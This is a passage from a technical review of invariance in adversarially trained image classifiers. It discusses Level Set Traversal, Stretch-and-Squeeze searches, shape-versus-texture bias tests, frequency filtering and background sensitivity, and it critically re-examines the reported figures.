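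The straightness of the lines is more distinctive, but the method makes it more likely. Balasubramanian and colleagues smooth the corrections with a running average, and they say this is why the end points often connect to the source in a straight line.

Most of the images in the triangles are blends, and people may not give a mixture of a goose, a terrier and a meerkat any single label. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) asked people to label blends of two images and found that they often gave some probability to classes other than the two in the blend. Under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, an image that people can't assign to any class doesn't count as an invariance failure, however confident the network is.

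Some of the confidence is also justified. On an even grid of 66 points, the source photo makes up at least half of the blend at 21, and "goose" may well be the best answer there. The triangle average counts confidence on these blends as invariance, along with confidence on images that look like terriers. People could label the 66 blends to separate the two, but each source has ten triangles, so this would take a lot of labelling.

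### The argument from singular values

Balasubramanian and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect robustness and insensitivity to go together. They consider a linear model whose matrix A is square and has no null space, so that every change to the input has some effect on the output. The smallest singular value of A is the least factor by which it stretches any change, just as the largest is the greatest:

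$$\sigma_{\max} = \max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\|Av\|}{\|v\|}, \qquad \sigma_{\min} = \min_{v\neq 0}\frac{\|Av\|}{\|v\|}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

The condition number κ is the ratio σ_max/σ_min. If κ is large, the model can't be moderately sensitive to changes in every direction. If σ_max is near 1, as one might expect of a robust model, then σ_min is tiny and some large changes hardly affect the output. A model with σ_min near 1 would instead have a huge σ_max, so some small changes would affect its output enormously.

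This proves that a trade-off exists when κ is fixed and large. To conclude that adversarial training makes insensitivity worse, we must also assume that training leaves κ roughly unchanged. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, so κ is 100. If training shrinks both factors tenfold, to 1 and 0.01, κ stays at 100 and the model becomes less sensitive in both directions. But training could instead lower the 10 to 1 and leave the 0.1 alone. That would reduce κ to 10 and make the model more robust without making it less sensitive in the second direction.

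Researchers could check that premise by repeating a calculation from *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) on a standard network and its robust counterpart to see whether κ changes. The paper computed singular values and condition numbers layer by layer, using linear approximations of a network around 50 CIFAR-10 test images.

Even a tiny σ_min wouldn't show that a network ignores something important, because the direction it ignores might be irrelevant to the class. The square matrix is also a poor model of a classifier, because a linear ImageNet classifier has only 1,000 logits and would completely ignore at least 149,528 independent input directions, with or without robust training. The singular values alone don't show whether those directions include important ones, such as the change from a goose to a terrier.

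A second argument in the paper has a similar gap. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave like a different linear function in each of many small regions. If a line crosses n regions, there are typically about 150,528 − n directions in which one chosen output stays constant in every region. This helps to explain why the search has so many directions to choose from, but not why it can move towards almost any photo of another class.

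### Do robust networks have larger confident regions?

A triangle is a thin slice of the space of images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the whole region in which a network gives a class more than 90% probability. They started from random noise, raised the probability by gradient ascent until it passed 90%, and repeated this up to a million times to see how the resulting images were spread out.

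One of their measures is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the images fill. If λ_j is the variance of the images along the j-th of their main directions, it equals

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The measured dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network. Across 18 networks, it fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust. Real photos of a single class fill only about 10 dimensions. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend, with the confidence threshold lowered to 80%.

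This can be consistent with the triangle results for ResNet-50, where the robust network's confident region looked larger, because the participation ratio measures how evenly the images spread, not how far they reach. For example, variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3. Raising the first to 4 makes the region larger but lowers the ratio to 36/18, or 2. A robust network's region could therefore reach farther towards other photos in a few directions and still have fewer dimensions.

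The thresholds also differ. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give 60–70% probability to the test images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold excludes many ordinary photos. The triangle measure covers the neighbourhood of real photos and compares the confidence there with each network's own starting level.

The distances agree better. Salvatore and colleagues also started the search from real photos of other classes and measured how far each one had to move before the network confidently classified it as a truck. These distances closely tracked the distances from noise, which were larger for more robust networks. Level Set Traversal moves toward photos of other classes instead of starting from them, and it gives the same ordering, with paths that stop farther from those photos when the network is robust.

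## Searching for the most different images that one output unit accepts

Level Set Traversal needs a target photo, so it can only test changes that an experimenter picked in advance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, which needs no target. It starts from a reference image, such as one of a cup, and searches for the most different image that still strongly activates the network's "cup" output unit, meaning that the "cup" logit stays high. The other logits are free to change, so this is a looser kind of invariance than the one Jacobsen and colleagues studied, which held all 1,000 logits fixed.

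People recognised the resulting images more often when they came from a robust network than from a standard one. But this advantage shrinks when the search measures difference in the network's deeper layers.

### Two goals and no gradients

The search doesn't edit pixels directly. It uses a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a picture. The generator learned from natural images, so its pictures tend to share their general look. The search then works as follows:

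1. Draw 50 random codes and turn each one into a picture.
2. Run the pictures through the network under test. Record the target unit's activation and all the activations at a chosen earlier stage.
3. Rank the pictures by how far they are from the reference at that stage and how well they preserve the unit's activation.
4. Use the best 30% to decide where to draw the next 50 codes, and repeat up to 500 times.

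In symbols, the search tries to make both of these quantities small:

$$-\|a^{\kappa}(x)-a^{\kappa}(x_{\text{ref}})\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |a_u(x)-a_u(x_{\text{ref}})|$$

Here a^κ(x) is the list of activations at stage κ for the picture x, and a_u(x) is the activation of the target unit. The first quantity is the "stretch" and the second is the "squeeze". Stage κ can be the pixels or a hidden layer.

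The two goals conflict, so the search ranks Pareto-optimal pictures higher. A picture is Pareto-optimal if no other picture is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Suppose three pictures are at distances of 200, 250 and 240 from the reference, and their activations are off by 3, 5 and 6. The third ranks lower because the second is both farther away and closer to the target activation. The first two are Pareto-optimal, because the first preserves the activation better and the second is farther away. Among equally ranked pictures, the search picks the one that preserves the activation better, because Tausani and colleagues found it hard to preserve the activation while increasing the distance.

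Reversing the goals turns the method into an adversarial attack, which changes the unit's activation as much as possible while keeping the image close to the reference.

The search never computes a gradient, so it could also work on a brain, where researchers can record responses but can't calculate how each one depends on the image. It also doesn't need every activation at the chosen stage, since measuring the distance with only 100 randomly chosen units of a hidden layer gave similar images.

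### How far the images get

The first experiment ran the search ten times for each of 77 output units of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The search measured distance from the unit's "most exciting image", a synthetic picture that an earlier search had built to activate the unit strongly. It used the ℓ2 distance between pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 1.

| Search | Distance from reference | Activation lost |
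|---|---|---|
| Invariant images | 271 ± 32 | 34% ± 11% |
| Adversarial images | 72 ± 12 | 111% ± 7% |

A loss above 100% means that the logit became negative.

An all-black image and an all-white image of this size are 388 apart, the square root of the number of pixel values (150,528). A distance of 271 is a root-mean-square change of 0.70 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photos. Rotating, shifting or resizing the reference changed it less, and the most extreme of these transformations reduced the activation much more. Researchers usually test invariance with such transformations, which can miss the largest changes that a unit tolerates.

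A logit that falls by 34% isn't strictly invariant. If a photo gives "cup" a logit of 12 and "candle" a logit of 9, a 34% drop lowers "cup" to 7.9, and the network's answer becomes "candle" if that logit stays at 9. The search doesn't control the other 999 logits, so it can't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

However, the loss is relative to an image designed to activate the unit unusually strongly. Most of the invariant images still activated their unit as much as the top 0.1% of natural photos do. Each class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so these images activate the unit about as strongly as photos of its own class.

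The 34% and the 271 describe one point on a trade-off between activation and distance from the reference image. Each run ends with a set of Pareto-optimal images, in which those farther from the reference activate the unit less. Tausani and colleagues analysed one image from each set. A stricter limit on the lost activation would have given a shorter distance.

The adversarial images are harder to interpret as failures, because the cup's unit should stop responding if the cup no longer looks like a cup. Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers with perturbations less than half this size, and Tausani and colleagues describe their own perturbations as semantically relevant rather than noise-like.

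Distance alone doesn't show that robust training makes a network more invariant. When the references were ordinary photos, the pixel-space search reached an average distance of 281 for the standard ResNet-50 and 282 for the robust one. This suggests that the generator and the range of pixel values limit the distance more than the network does.

The robust network's images varied more from run to run. Its pixel-space images for a single unit were on average 1.03 times as far apart as two photos of the same class, compared with 0.69 times for the standard network. The robust network's images also varied more at both hidden layers. A robust unit may therefore accept a wider range of extreme images, though the two networks' searches also stopped at different points.

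### What changes at each layer

Tausani and colleagues repeated the search with the distance measured at two hidden layers, one in the middle of the network and one near the end. The images changed in different ways:

- In pixel space, the search mainly changed luminance and contrast.
- In the middle layer, it changed texture and colour.
- In the late layer, it changed the viewpoint or pose, or produced several copies of the object.

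The same pattern appeared for the standard network, but its images were harder to interpret.

The pixel-space result partly follows from the search objective. Turning every dark value white and every light value black gives the image farthest from a reference in pixel space, so a search that maximizes pixel distance will change brightness if the unit still accepts the image. The experiment shows that the unit tolerates large changes in brightness, but it does not show that the unit tolerates them better than changes in pose.

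To check that the three groups differ, Tausani and colleagues generated 2,310 images and trained a simple classifier to tell from the pixels which stage the search had used. They first compressed each image to a small number of principal components, the main directions in which the images vary. With a few tens of components, the classifier was almost perfect for the standard network and more than 80% accurate for the robust one, compared with 33% for guessing. This confirms that the groups look different, but the descriptions "texture" and "pose" come from looking at examples, and nobody measured how much either had changed.

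The images also change in many ways at once. If a cup appears with a new colour, texture and background, we can't tell how its unit would respond to the new colour alone. One change may have lowered the activation while another raised it by about as much. Tests of named attributes avoid this problem by changing one attribute at a time.

Tausani and colleagues generated 500 images per stage for the robust network's "chickadee" unit to estimate in how many independent ways the images vary. Capturing 95% of the variance took 230 to 340 principal components, depending on the stage. A method that allows for curved sets of images gave an estimate of only 10 to 30 dimensions. The two estimates can both be right, because a few underlying changes, such as turning the bird or changing the light, can move an image along a curve that passes through many pixel directions. Both estimates were lowest for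 pixel space and highest for the middle layer. The analysis covered only one unit and no standard network, so it provides little evidence about the effect of robust training.

### Can people still name the object?

Tausani and colleagues tested whether images that activate an output unit, such as the one for "cup", look like that object to people. They used 25 online participants and 12 ImageNet categories, including goldfish, candle, minibus and soccer ball. The search used ordinary photos as references and produced six images for each photo, one for each combination of network (standard or robust) and stage (pixels, middle or late).

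Participants saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by a 20-millisecond blank and a burst of visual noise. They then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Feather and colleagues showed metamers for much longer, 300 milliseconds, so some mistakes here may come from the brief view rather than the image.

Tausani and colleagues plot people's accuracies without printing the numbers, but their statistical tests give the directions:

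- Averaged over the three stages, people recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's (z = 36.6, p < 0.0001). A z-value is a difference divided by its standard error.
- For the robust network, recognition fell at each step from pixels to the middle layer to the late layer.
- For the standard network, late-layer images were easier to recognise than images from the other two stages, which did not differ significantly. (The table gives the comparison between the late and middle layers a minus sign, but the other comparisons and the text imply that it should be positive.)

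Other networks also classified the images. They covered six architectures, each in a standard version and a version adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Where the search measured distance | Standard observers: images from standard network | Standard observers: images from robust network | Robust observers: images from standard network | Robust observers: images from robust network |
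|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 39.7% | 84.3% | 22.4% | 93.6% |
| Middle layer | 47.6% | 72.2% | 25.6% | 85.7% |
| Late layer | 77.9% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 88.8% |

For standard observers, the robust network's advantage falls from about 45 percentage points in pixel space to 25 in the middle layer, and then becomes a deficit of 6. The standard observers differed so much from one another that this deficit is within the uncertainty. For robust observers, the advantage falls from 71 points to 25.

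Most of this change comes from the standard network, whose images become about 40 points easier to recognise between pixel space and the late layer. The robust network's images become only 5 to 12 points harder to recognise.

Tausani and colleagues changed their interpretation of these results between versions of the paper, although the tests on people are the same in both. In the first version, they treated the better recognition of the robust network's images as evidence that robust networks are better models of human vision. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they conclude that ℓ2 adversarial training does not make high-level invariances more interpretable.

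The newer conclusion fits the results from the standard observers but not the robust ones, which still recognised the robust network's late-layer images much more often (88.8% compared with 63.6%). The planned statistical tests of people's answers don't settle the question, because they compared the two networks only on the average over all three stages, not at the late layer. The safer conclusion is that the robust network's advantage shrinks with depth. It is less clear whether any of it remains for people at the late layer.

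Observer networks aren't always good substitutes for people. In the first version of the paper, three large standard networks recognised images from the standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 about equally well, while people found the standard version's images much harder to recognise. Those images apparently contain patterns that large standard networks associate with the right class but people don't notice.

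Not all of people's mistakes indicate invariance failures, because images that fit no class don't count as such failures. The test required everyone to pick one of 12 categories, and its accuracy scores don't distinguish people who saw a candle from people who guessed.

### Why deeper might be easier for a standard network

Tausani and colleagues suggest that the opposite trends reflect differences in how the two networks process changes to an image. In the standard network, a change that the search introduced at one stage showed up mainly at nearby layers, whereas in the robust network it spread over more layers.

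A simpler possibility is that the search gets far from the reference in a late layer by adding more object parts, which that layer responds to. These additions, such as a second cup or the same cup from another side, keep the class visible. The examples fit this explanation, but they don't explain why the robust network shows the opposite trend.

The searches also differed in how well they preserved the activation. A run ended early once 90% of its pictures activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photo in the ImageNet training set. In the experiment on 77 units, the share of runs that used all 500 rounds without reaching this level was:

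| Stage | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 87% | 63% |
| Middle layer | 33% | 36% |
| Late layer | 6% | 21% |

The standard network's pixel-space runs that fell short averaged 77% of the best photo's activation. If pixel-space runs also fell short in the recognition test, the standard network's late-layer images may have been easier to name partly because they activated the class's output unit more strongly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the robust network's pixel-space images were the easiest to recognise even though its pixel-space runs fell short most often.

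### ℓ∞-robust networks and vision transformers

The decline with depth may not occur with all adversarial training. Tausani and colleagues repeated the search on a ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. This network's images were also easier to recognise on average than the standard network's, but other ℓ∞-robust networks' accuracy on them stayed near its maximum or rose as the search moved to deeper layers.

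No people took part in this test. Networks trained in the same way may share invariances that people don't have, so high agreement among them doesn't show that the images look right to people. The result does show that the pattern for ℓ2-robust networks shouldn't be generalised to all robust networks.

They also tested two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and one trained on images paired with captions (CLIP), with a classifier added on top. Pixel-space images again differed mostly in luminance, and other networks recognised them poorly. Images from the middle and late layers looked alike and were about equally easy to recognise, which fits the view that transformers process images in less distinct stages than convolutional networks do. The results for DeiT-S suggested that robust training affects transformers differently, but this experiment can't test that because neither transformer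 had adversarial training.

### What the generator leaves out

The search can only find images that its generator can produce. A code has 4,096 numbers and an image has 150,528, so the generator cannot produce most possible images. Tausani and colleagues found that the standard network's images lacked the fine, high-frequency patterns that usually appear in images designed to excite its units, and they attribute this to the generator. They chose an older generator because newer ones impose stronger assumptions about what an image should look like.

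This restriction probably makes the standard network look better than it is, because many of its known invariances involve noise-like images, which the generator rarely produces. For the same photos, other standard networks recognised only 31% of the standard ResNet-50's late-layer metamers, compared with 78% of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images. Robust networks recognised 12% of the metamers and 64% of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images.

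The two methods differ in their goals as well as in the generator, because metamers match a reference photo's activations across a whole layer and Stretch-and-Squeeze preserves one logit. The standard network's metamers were also poorly matched at the late layer, where they were on average 357 from their reference photos, hardly closer than two photos of the same class (385). For the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. Making metamers with the same generator would show how much of the gap in recognition comes from the generator and how much from the goals.

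## Changing colour, texture, shape and background one at a time

Tests of named attributes, unlike Stretch-and-Squeeze, are meant to change only one property of a picture, such as its colour or background.

Most of these tests measure a classifier's final decisions. Their results mostly show that changing an object's texture harms adversarially trained convolutional networks less than it harms standard ones, and that breaking up its shape harms them more. There is much less evidence about background, and very little about colour.

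### Correcting for low confidence

The simplest test is to edit one attribute, such as the colour of a car, and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls and how often the model's answer changes. Both measures also depend on how confident the model was before the edit, and robust models tend to be less confident. For example, if a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.35 before the edit, that probability can fall by at most 0.35, however much the model relies on colour.

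One correction is to divide the drop by the drop that occurs when the whole object is removed:

$$s_a = \frac{p(x)-p(x_a)}{p(x)-p(x_\varnothing)}$$

Here p is the probability of the correct class, x is the original image, x_a is the image with attribute a edited, and x_∅ is the image without the object. A ratio of 0 means the edit did not change p, and a ratio of 1 means it lowered p as much as removing the object did.

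The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the original | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| After recolouring | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| After removing the object | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cost of recolouring | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Cost of removal | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Recolouring lowers the standard model's predicted probability five times as much as the robust model's. After the correction for confidence, the standard model is only about 1.7 times as sensitive. The robust model responds less to colour, but most of the original gap came from its lower confidence.

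Counting only changed decisions can give the opposite result, making the robust model look more sensitive to colour. After recolouring, the standard model still gives the correct class a probability of 0.55, so no other class can have a higher one. The robust model's probability for the correct class falls to 0.27, so its answer changes if another class has 0.30.

If a model recognises boats partly by the water around them, removing the boat causes only a small drop, which raises the ratio for every other edit. The ratio also becomes erratic on images where removal causes almost no drop, so it is safer to average the drops over many images before dividing. Image editors can also leave faint pixel traces that affect the two models differently, so the test needs a control edit that repaints the object in its own colour.

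The experiments on shape and texture report which labels the models chose, not this ratio. Several of them test only images that the models classified correctly before the edit. This removes differences in accuracy but not in confidence, because a model may have chosen the correct label by only a small margin.

### Cat shapes with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues devised a test that makes two attributes compete. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

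$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran this test on three architectures. They trained the robust versions with an ℓ2 radius of 3. They used 1,200 images in 16 categories, after dropping 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

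| Architecture | Shape bias, standard | Shape bias, robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% |

Adult humans score about 96%. Robust training therefore covers more than half of the distance between a standard ResNet-50 and people.

The robust networks' higher shape bias reflects more shape answers. This needs checking because the formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so a network that only stopped giving texture answers would also score higher, without recognising shapes any better. Each network matched one of the cues on 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images. If the percentages are simple shares of those matching answers, every robust network gave at least 437 shape answers, and no standard network gave more than 231.

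The score is still relative, so a robust network that responded strongly to texture but even more strongly to shape would get the same score as one that ignored texture completely. People call the elephant-skinned cat a cat, so a network that does the same agrees with the oracle, and its shape answer is not an invariance failure.

Chen and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, a method called AdvProp. Their shape biases were 31.8% and 36.9%, much closer to the standard network's than to the fully robust one's. Yet their reported accuracy under attack was 69% and 74%, about twice the fully robust ResNet-50's 36%. If those figures are right, a network can withstand small perturbations while still following texture most of the time. However, the attack took only seven steps, and a stronger one might have lowered the scores. The fully robust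 network's shift towards shape came with a large drop in clean accuracy, to 58%, while the AdvProp networks shifted only slightly and stayed at 77%, with no loss.

### Removing texture or breaking up shape

Researchers can damage one cue and measure how well the network classifies images using what is left, instead of making two cues compete. Zhang and Zhu (2019) did this in three ways in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*.

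- *Stylising* repaints each test image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This destroys most of the texture and keeps the overall shape.
- *Saturating* pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which wipes out fine shading and keeps strong edges. In this experiment the word has nothing to do with how vivid the colours are.
- *Patch-shuffling* cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. This destroys the overall shape and keeps the texture inside each square.

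The saturation step has a formula. A pixel value v becomes

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 nothing changes. At p = 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = 1,024 it becomes 0.998.

Zhang and Zhu trained eleven ResNet-18s on each of three datasets. They trained nine adversarially and two on ordinary images. One of those two was "underfitted" and about as inaccurate as the robust networks. It is a useful control because robust networks make more mistakes on clean images than normal ones, and any weak network might handle damaged images differently.

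The results below are for Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories. The last three columns cover only images that the network classified correctly before the change. The robust networks have ℓ∞ radii of 1/255 and 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Stylised | Saturated, p = 1,024 | Shuffled, 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
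| Underfitted | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 33.4% |
| Robust, 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| Robust, 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 20.1% |

The saturation result is the clearest. The underfitted network scores barely higher than the standard one, so low accuracy can't explain the robust networks' advantage. That advantage also grows with the radius. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where the score rose from 31.1% for the standard network to 64.6% for the robust network at a radius of 8/255.

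Stylising gives a weaker result, and every network misclassifies most stylised images. The robust networks lead by only 3 to 5 points on Caltech-256, and the one with the smaller radius does slightly better. The gap is wider on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, where the robust network with a radius of 8/255 classifies 18.8% of stylised images correctly, compared with 7.3% for the standard network and 7.2% for the underfitted one.

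Patch-shuffling hurts the robust networks more than the standard network, but much of the difference also appears in the underfitted control network. On the 4×4 grid, the standard network scores about 31 points higher than the network with radius 8/255 and 18 points higher than the underfitted network, so more than half of the gap may come from weaker training in general. On the 2×2 grid, the standard network scores 84.8%, the underfitted network 75.6% and the network with radius 8/255 58.1%, so weaker training may explain only about a third of the gap.

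Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on ImageNet. For each architecture, they used only the photos that both the standard and the robust version classified correctly, which left between 17,693 and 27,343. Their black-and-white images have no greys. Their silhouettes show only the object's outline, and an answer counts as correct if it falls in the right one of 16 broad categories, such as "bird".

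| Network | Shuffled | Stylised | Black-and-white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, robust | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

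The paper says that the robust networks did better on all three kinds of image without normal texture, but in its table the robust GoogLeNet scored slightly lower than the standard one on stylised images and led by only about one point on black-and-white images. The effect is large for the ResNet-50 and mixed for the GoogLeNet, so its size depends a lot on the architecture.

The experiment had no underfitted control. Robust networks are usually less confident, so some of their losses on shuffled images may come from images they had only narrowly classified correctly before shuffling. Their lower confidence is also a disadvantage in the other three columns, so their gains there are more convincing than their losses on shuffled images.

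### Outlines or coarse patterns?

When a robust ResNet-50 classifies an image by either its shape or its texture, it follows shape 70% of the time. Yet it recognises only 22% of silhouettes, even though it recognised all the original photos, so an outline alone is evidently not enough for it. Segmentation errors may explain some of the failures, because a program drew the silhouettes and nobody corrected them.

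Another experiment by Zhang and Zhu suggests what else the robust networks use. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to fine grain. Zhang and Zhu removed either the fine patterns or the broad ones from the Caltech-256 test images:

| Network | Only broad patterns left | Only fine patterns left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8% | 16.5% |
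| Underfitted | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Robust | 71.1% | 3.6% |

This difference is far larger than any in the shape and texture tests. When Zhang and Zhu instead removed a random selection of frequencies, the standard and robust networks scored almost the same (73.5% and 73.4%), so the robust network isn't better at handling missing information in general.

It is safer to say that robust networks use coarse patterns than that they rely on shape. Zhang and Zhu read the result as support for a shape bias, since shapes tend to be broad and textures fine. But a large patch of green grass is also a broad pattern, and so is a yellow blob where a banana would be. The result therefore fits equally well with a network that recognises objects by their shape and one that recognises scenes by their layout of coloured patches.

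The networks' weights are partly consistent with this. Chen and colleagues measured the total variation of the filters, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and is low when the filters are smooth. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18 to 20, although this architecture shifted most strongly towards shape, so the shift does not require filters to become smoother.

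Doing well on saturated images isn't always desirable either. The toy digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white would pass Zhang and Zhu's saturation test almost perfectly, yet it misses digits redrawn in grey. People can usually still name the object in a saturated photograph, so a classifier should keep the same label, but this tolerance becomes excessive invariance when faint shades determine the class.

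### What the hidden units respond to

The tests so far examine the networks' final answers. Chen and colleagues also examined the hidden channels with Network Dissection, which gives each channel a label such as "dog", "striped" or "red". A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at every position in the image. The method compares the area where a channel is active with areas people have marked for about 1,400 concepts. It scores each match by intersection over union, the area shared by both divided by the area covered by either. If a channel is active on 40 pixels, the marked dog covers 60, and they share 20, the score is 20/80, or 0.25. The channel gets the label of its best-scoring concept.

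Adversarial training changed the number of channels with each kind of label:

| Architecture | Colour | Texture | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | +117% | +7% | −28% |
| GoogLeNet | +102% | +34% | −20% |

The networks that follow shape have more texture detectors, which looks like a contradiction. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images has the same combination, with a shape bias of 81% and more colour and texture channels than a standard ResNet-50. The combination therefore isn't unique to adversarial training.

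An ablation experiment by Chen and colleagues partly explains this. They switched off one channel at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers on the cue-conflict images changed. Switching off a "texture" channel changed about twice as many texture answers as shape answers in the standard AlexNet, but about as many of each in the robust AlexNet. One channel in the standard AlexNet is labelled "spiralled", a texture, but it responds to wheels and clocks, and switching it off changed 18 shape answers and 22 texture answers. The label is the best match from a fixed list of concepts that has no entries for simple parts of shapes, such as single lines.

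A channel's label is thus poor evidence of what the decision depends on. Having twice as many colour channels means more of the network responds to colour, but the final layers could give those channels little weight.

### Where shape and background part ways

A network that relies less on an object's texture might rely more on the background instead of the object's other features. The cue-conflict test compares only shape and texture, so it doesn't measure reliance on the background separately. Some internal differences suggest that the robust AlexNet relies more on surroundings than the standard AlexNet does. It has 40 more "sky" channels, 12 more "ceiling" channels and 30 fewer "dog" channels.

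Testing this requires images with marked object boundaries. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) provides such a dataset, RIVAL10, which sorts ImageNet photos into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each class combines two ImageNet classes. Every photo has a mask of the whole object, a yes-or-no label for each of 18 attributes, and a mask for each attribute present.

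With these masks, an experimenter can add the same noise first to the object and then to the background, and compare how much accuracy the model loses in each case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model loses 30 points when the noise covers the object and 10 when it covers the background, while another loses 16 and 12. The second model is much less sensitive to noise on the object, but it relies more on the background relative to the object. Because robust training reduces the effect of noise everywhere, a fair comparison with a standard model has to use the relative size of the two losses, not the object loss alone. Backgrounds also often cover more pixels than objects do, so the same noise per pixel often adds more total noise to the background.

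The attribute masks allow the same test on a single attribute only when that attribute occupies one part of the object. For seven attributes (metallic, hairy, wet, tall, long, rectangular and patterned), *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* uses the mask of the whole object, so blacking out "metallic" removes the object itself, and the ratio s_a is 1 for every model. Testing an attribute of the whole surface requires an edit that changes the surface and keeps the object.

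More recent evidence on background comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They compared adversarial training with a training schedule modelled on how human sight matures between birth and the age of 25. Early in training, the network sees blurred images with little colour and without their weaker patterns. The images then gradually become sharp and colourful. The schedule fades colour in by mixing a grey copy of each image with the original:

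$$I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$$

S_t is a person's sensitivity to colour at age t, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

On a dataset of 1.5 million photos in 565 everyday categories, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. Networks trained with three versions of the schedule reached 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The one that reached 0.70 was slightly more accurate than the normal network (65.0% compared with 63.0%), so a stronger preference for shape doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

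An adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than all three versions of the schedule, and far lower than people's. Lu and colleagues plot this result without giving the number, and it comes from a single training run. The radius also matters, but they trained adversarial networks at 0.001 (about a quarter of 1/255), 1/255 and 4/255, and the caption doesn't identify which one the comparison shows. The robust ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues tested had a shape bias of 70%, about the same as the weakest version of the schedule, although the training images differ and Lu and colleagues report the median over categories instead of an overall share. The schedule probably produces a stronger shape bias than adversarial training, but this comparison doesn't establish by how much.

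Lu and colleagues then used a harder test of shape, in which a scene contains a hidden figure, such as a teapot in a forest. The 6,874 images cover 16 figures and 11 scenes. *Shape recall* is the share of images in which the network identifies the figure, and *scene recall* is the share in which it identifies the scene.

| ResNet-50 | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 8.7% |
| Trained on stylised images | 14.3% |
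| Schedule version with the strongest shape bias | 36.2% |

The network trained on stylised images is among the most shape-biased on cue-conflict images, yet it finds few of the hidden figures. The two tests evidently measure different abilities. Cue-conflict images test whether the network classifies an object by its outline rather than its surface, while hidden figures test whether it can pick out an outline made of parts of a scene.

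For the adversarially trained network, Lu and colleagues show only a map of its penultimate layer and heat maps of the image regions behind its decisions. The map places images with similar activations close together. Images cluster by scene for this network, as they do for the normal network, but by figure for the networks trained on the schedule. The heat maps also put more weight on the object for the networks trained on the schedule than for the adversarially trained one.

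The map is suggestive, but it reduces 2,048 activations to two dimensions and doesn't show the network's final answer. The layer could still encode shape in a way the map doesn't show. Reporting shape recall and scene recall for the adversarially trained network would settle whether it names the scene about 60% of the time, as most other networks do.

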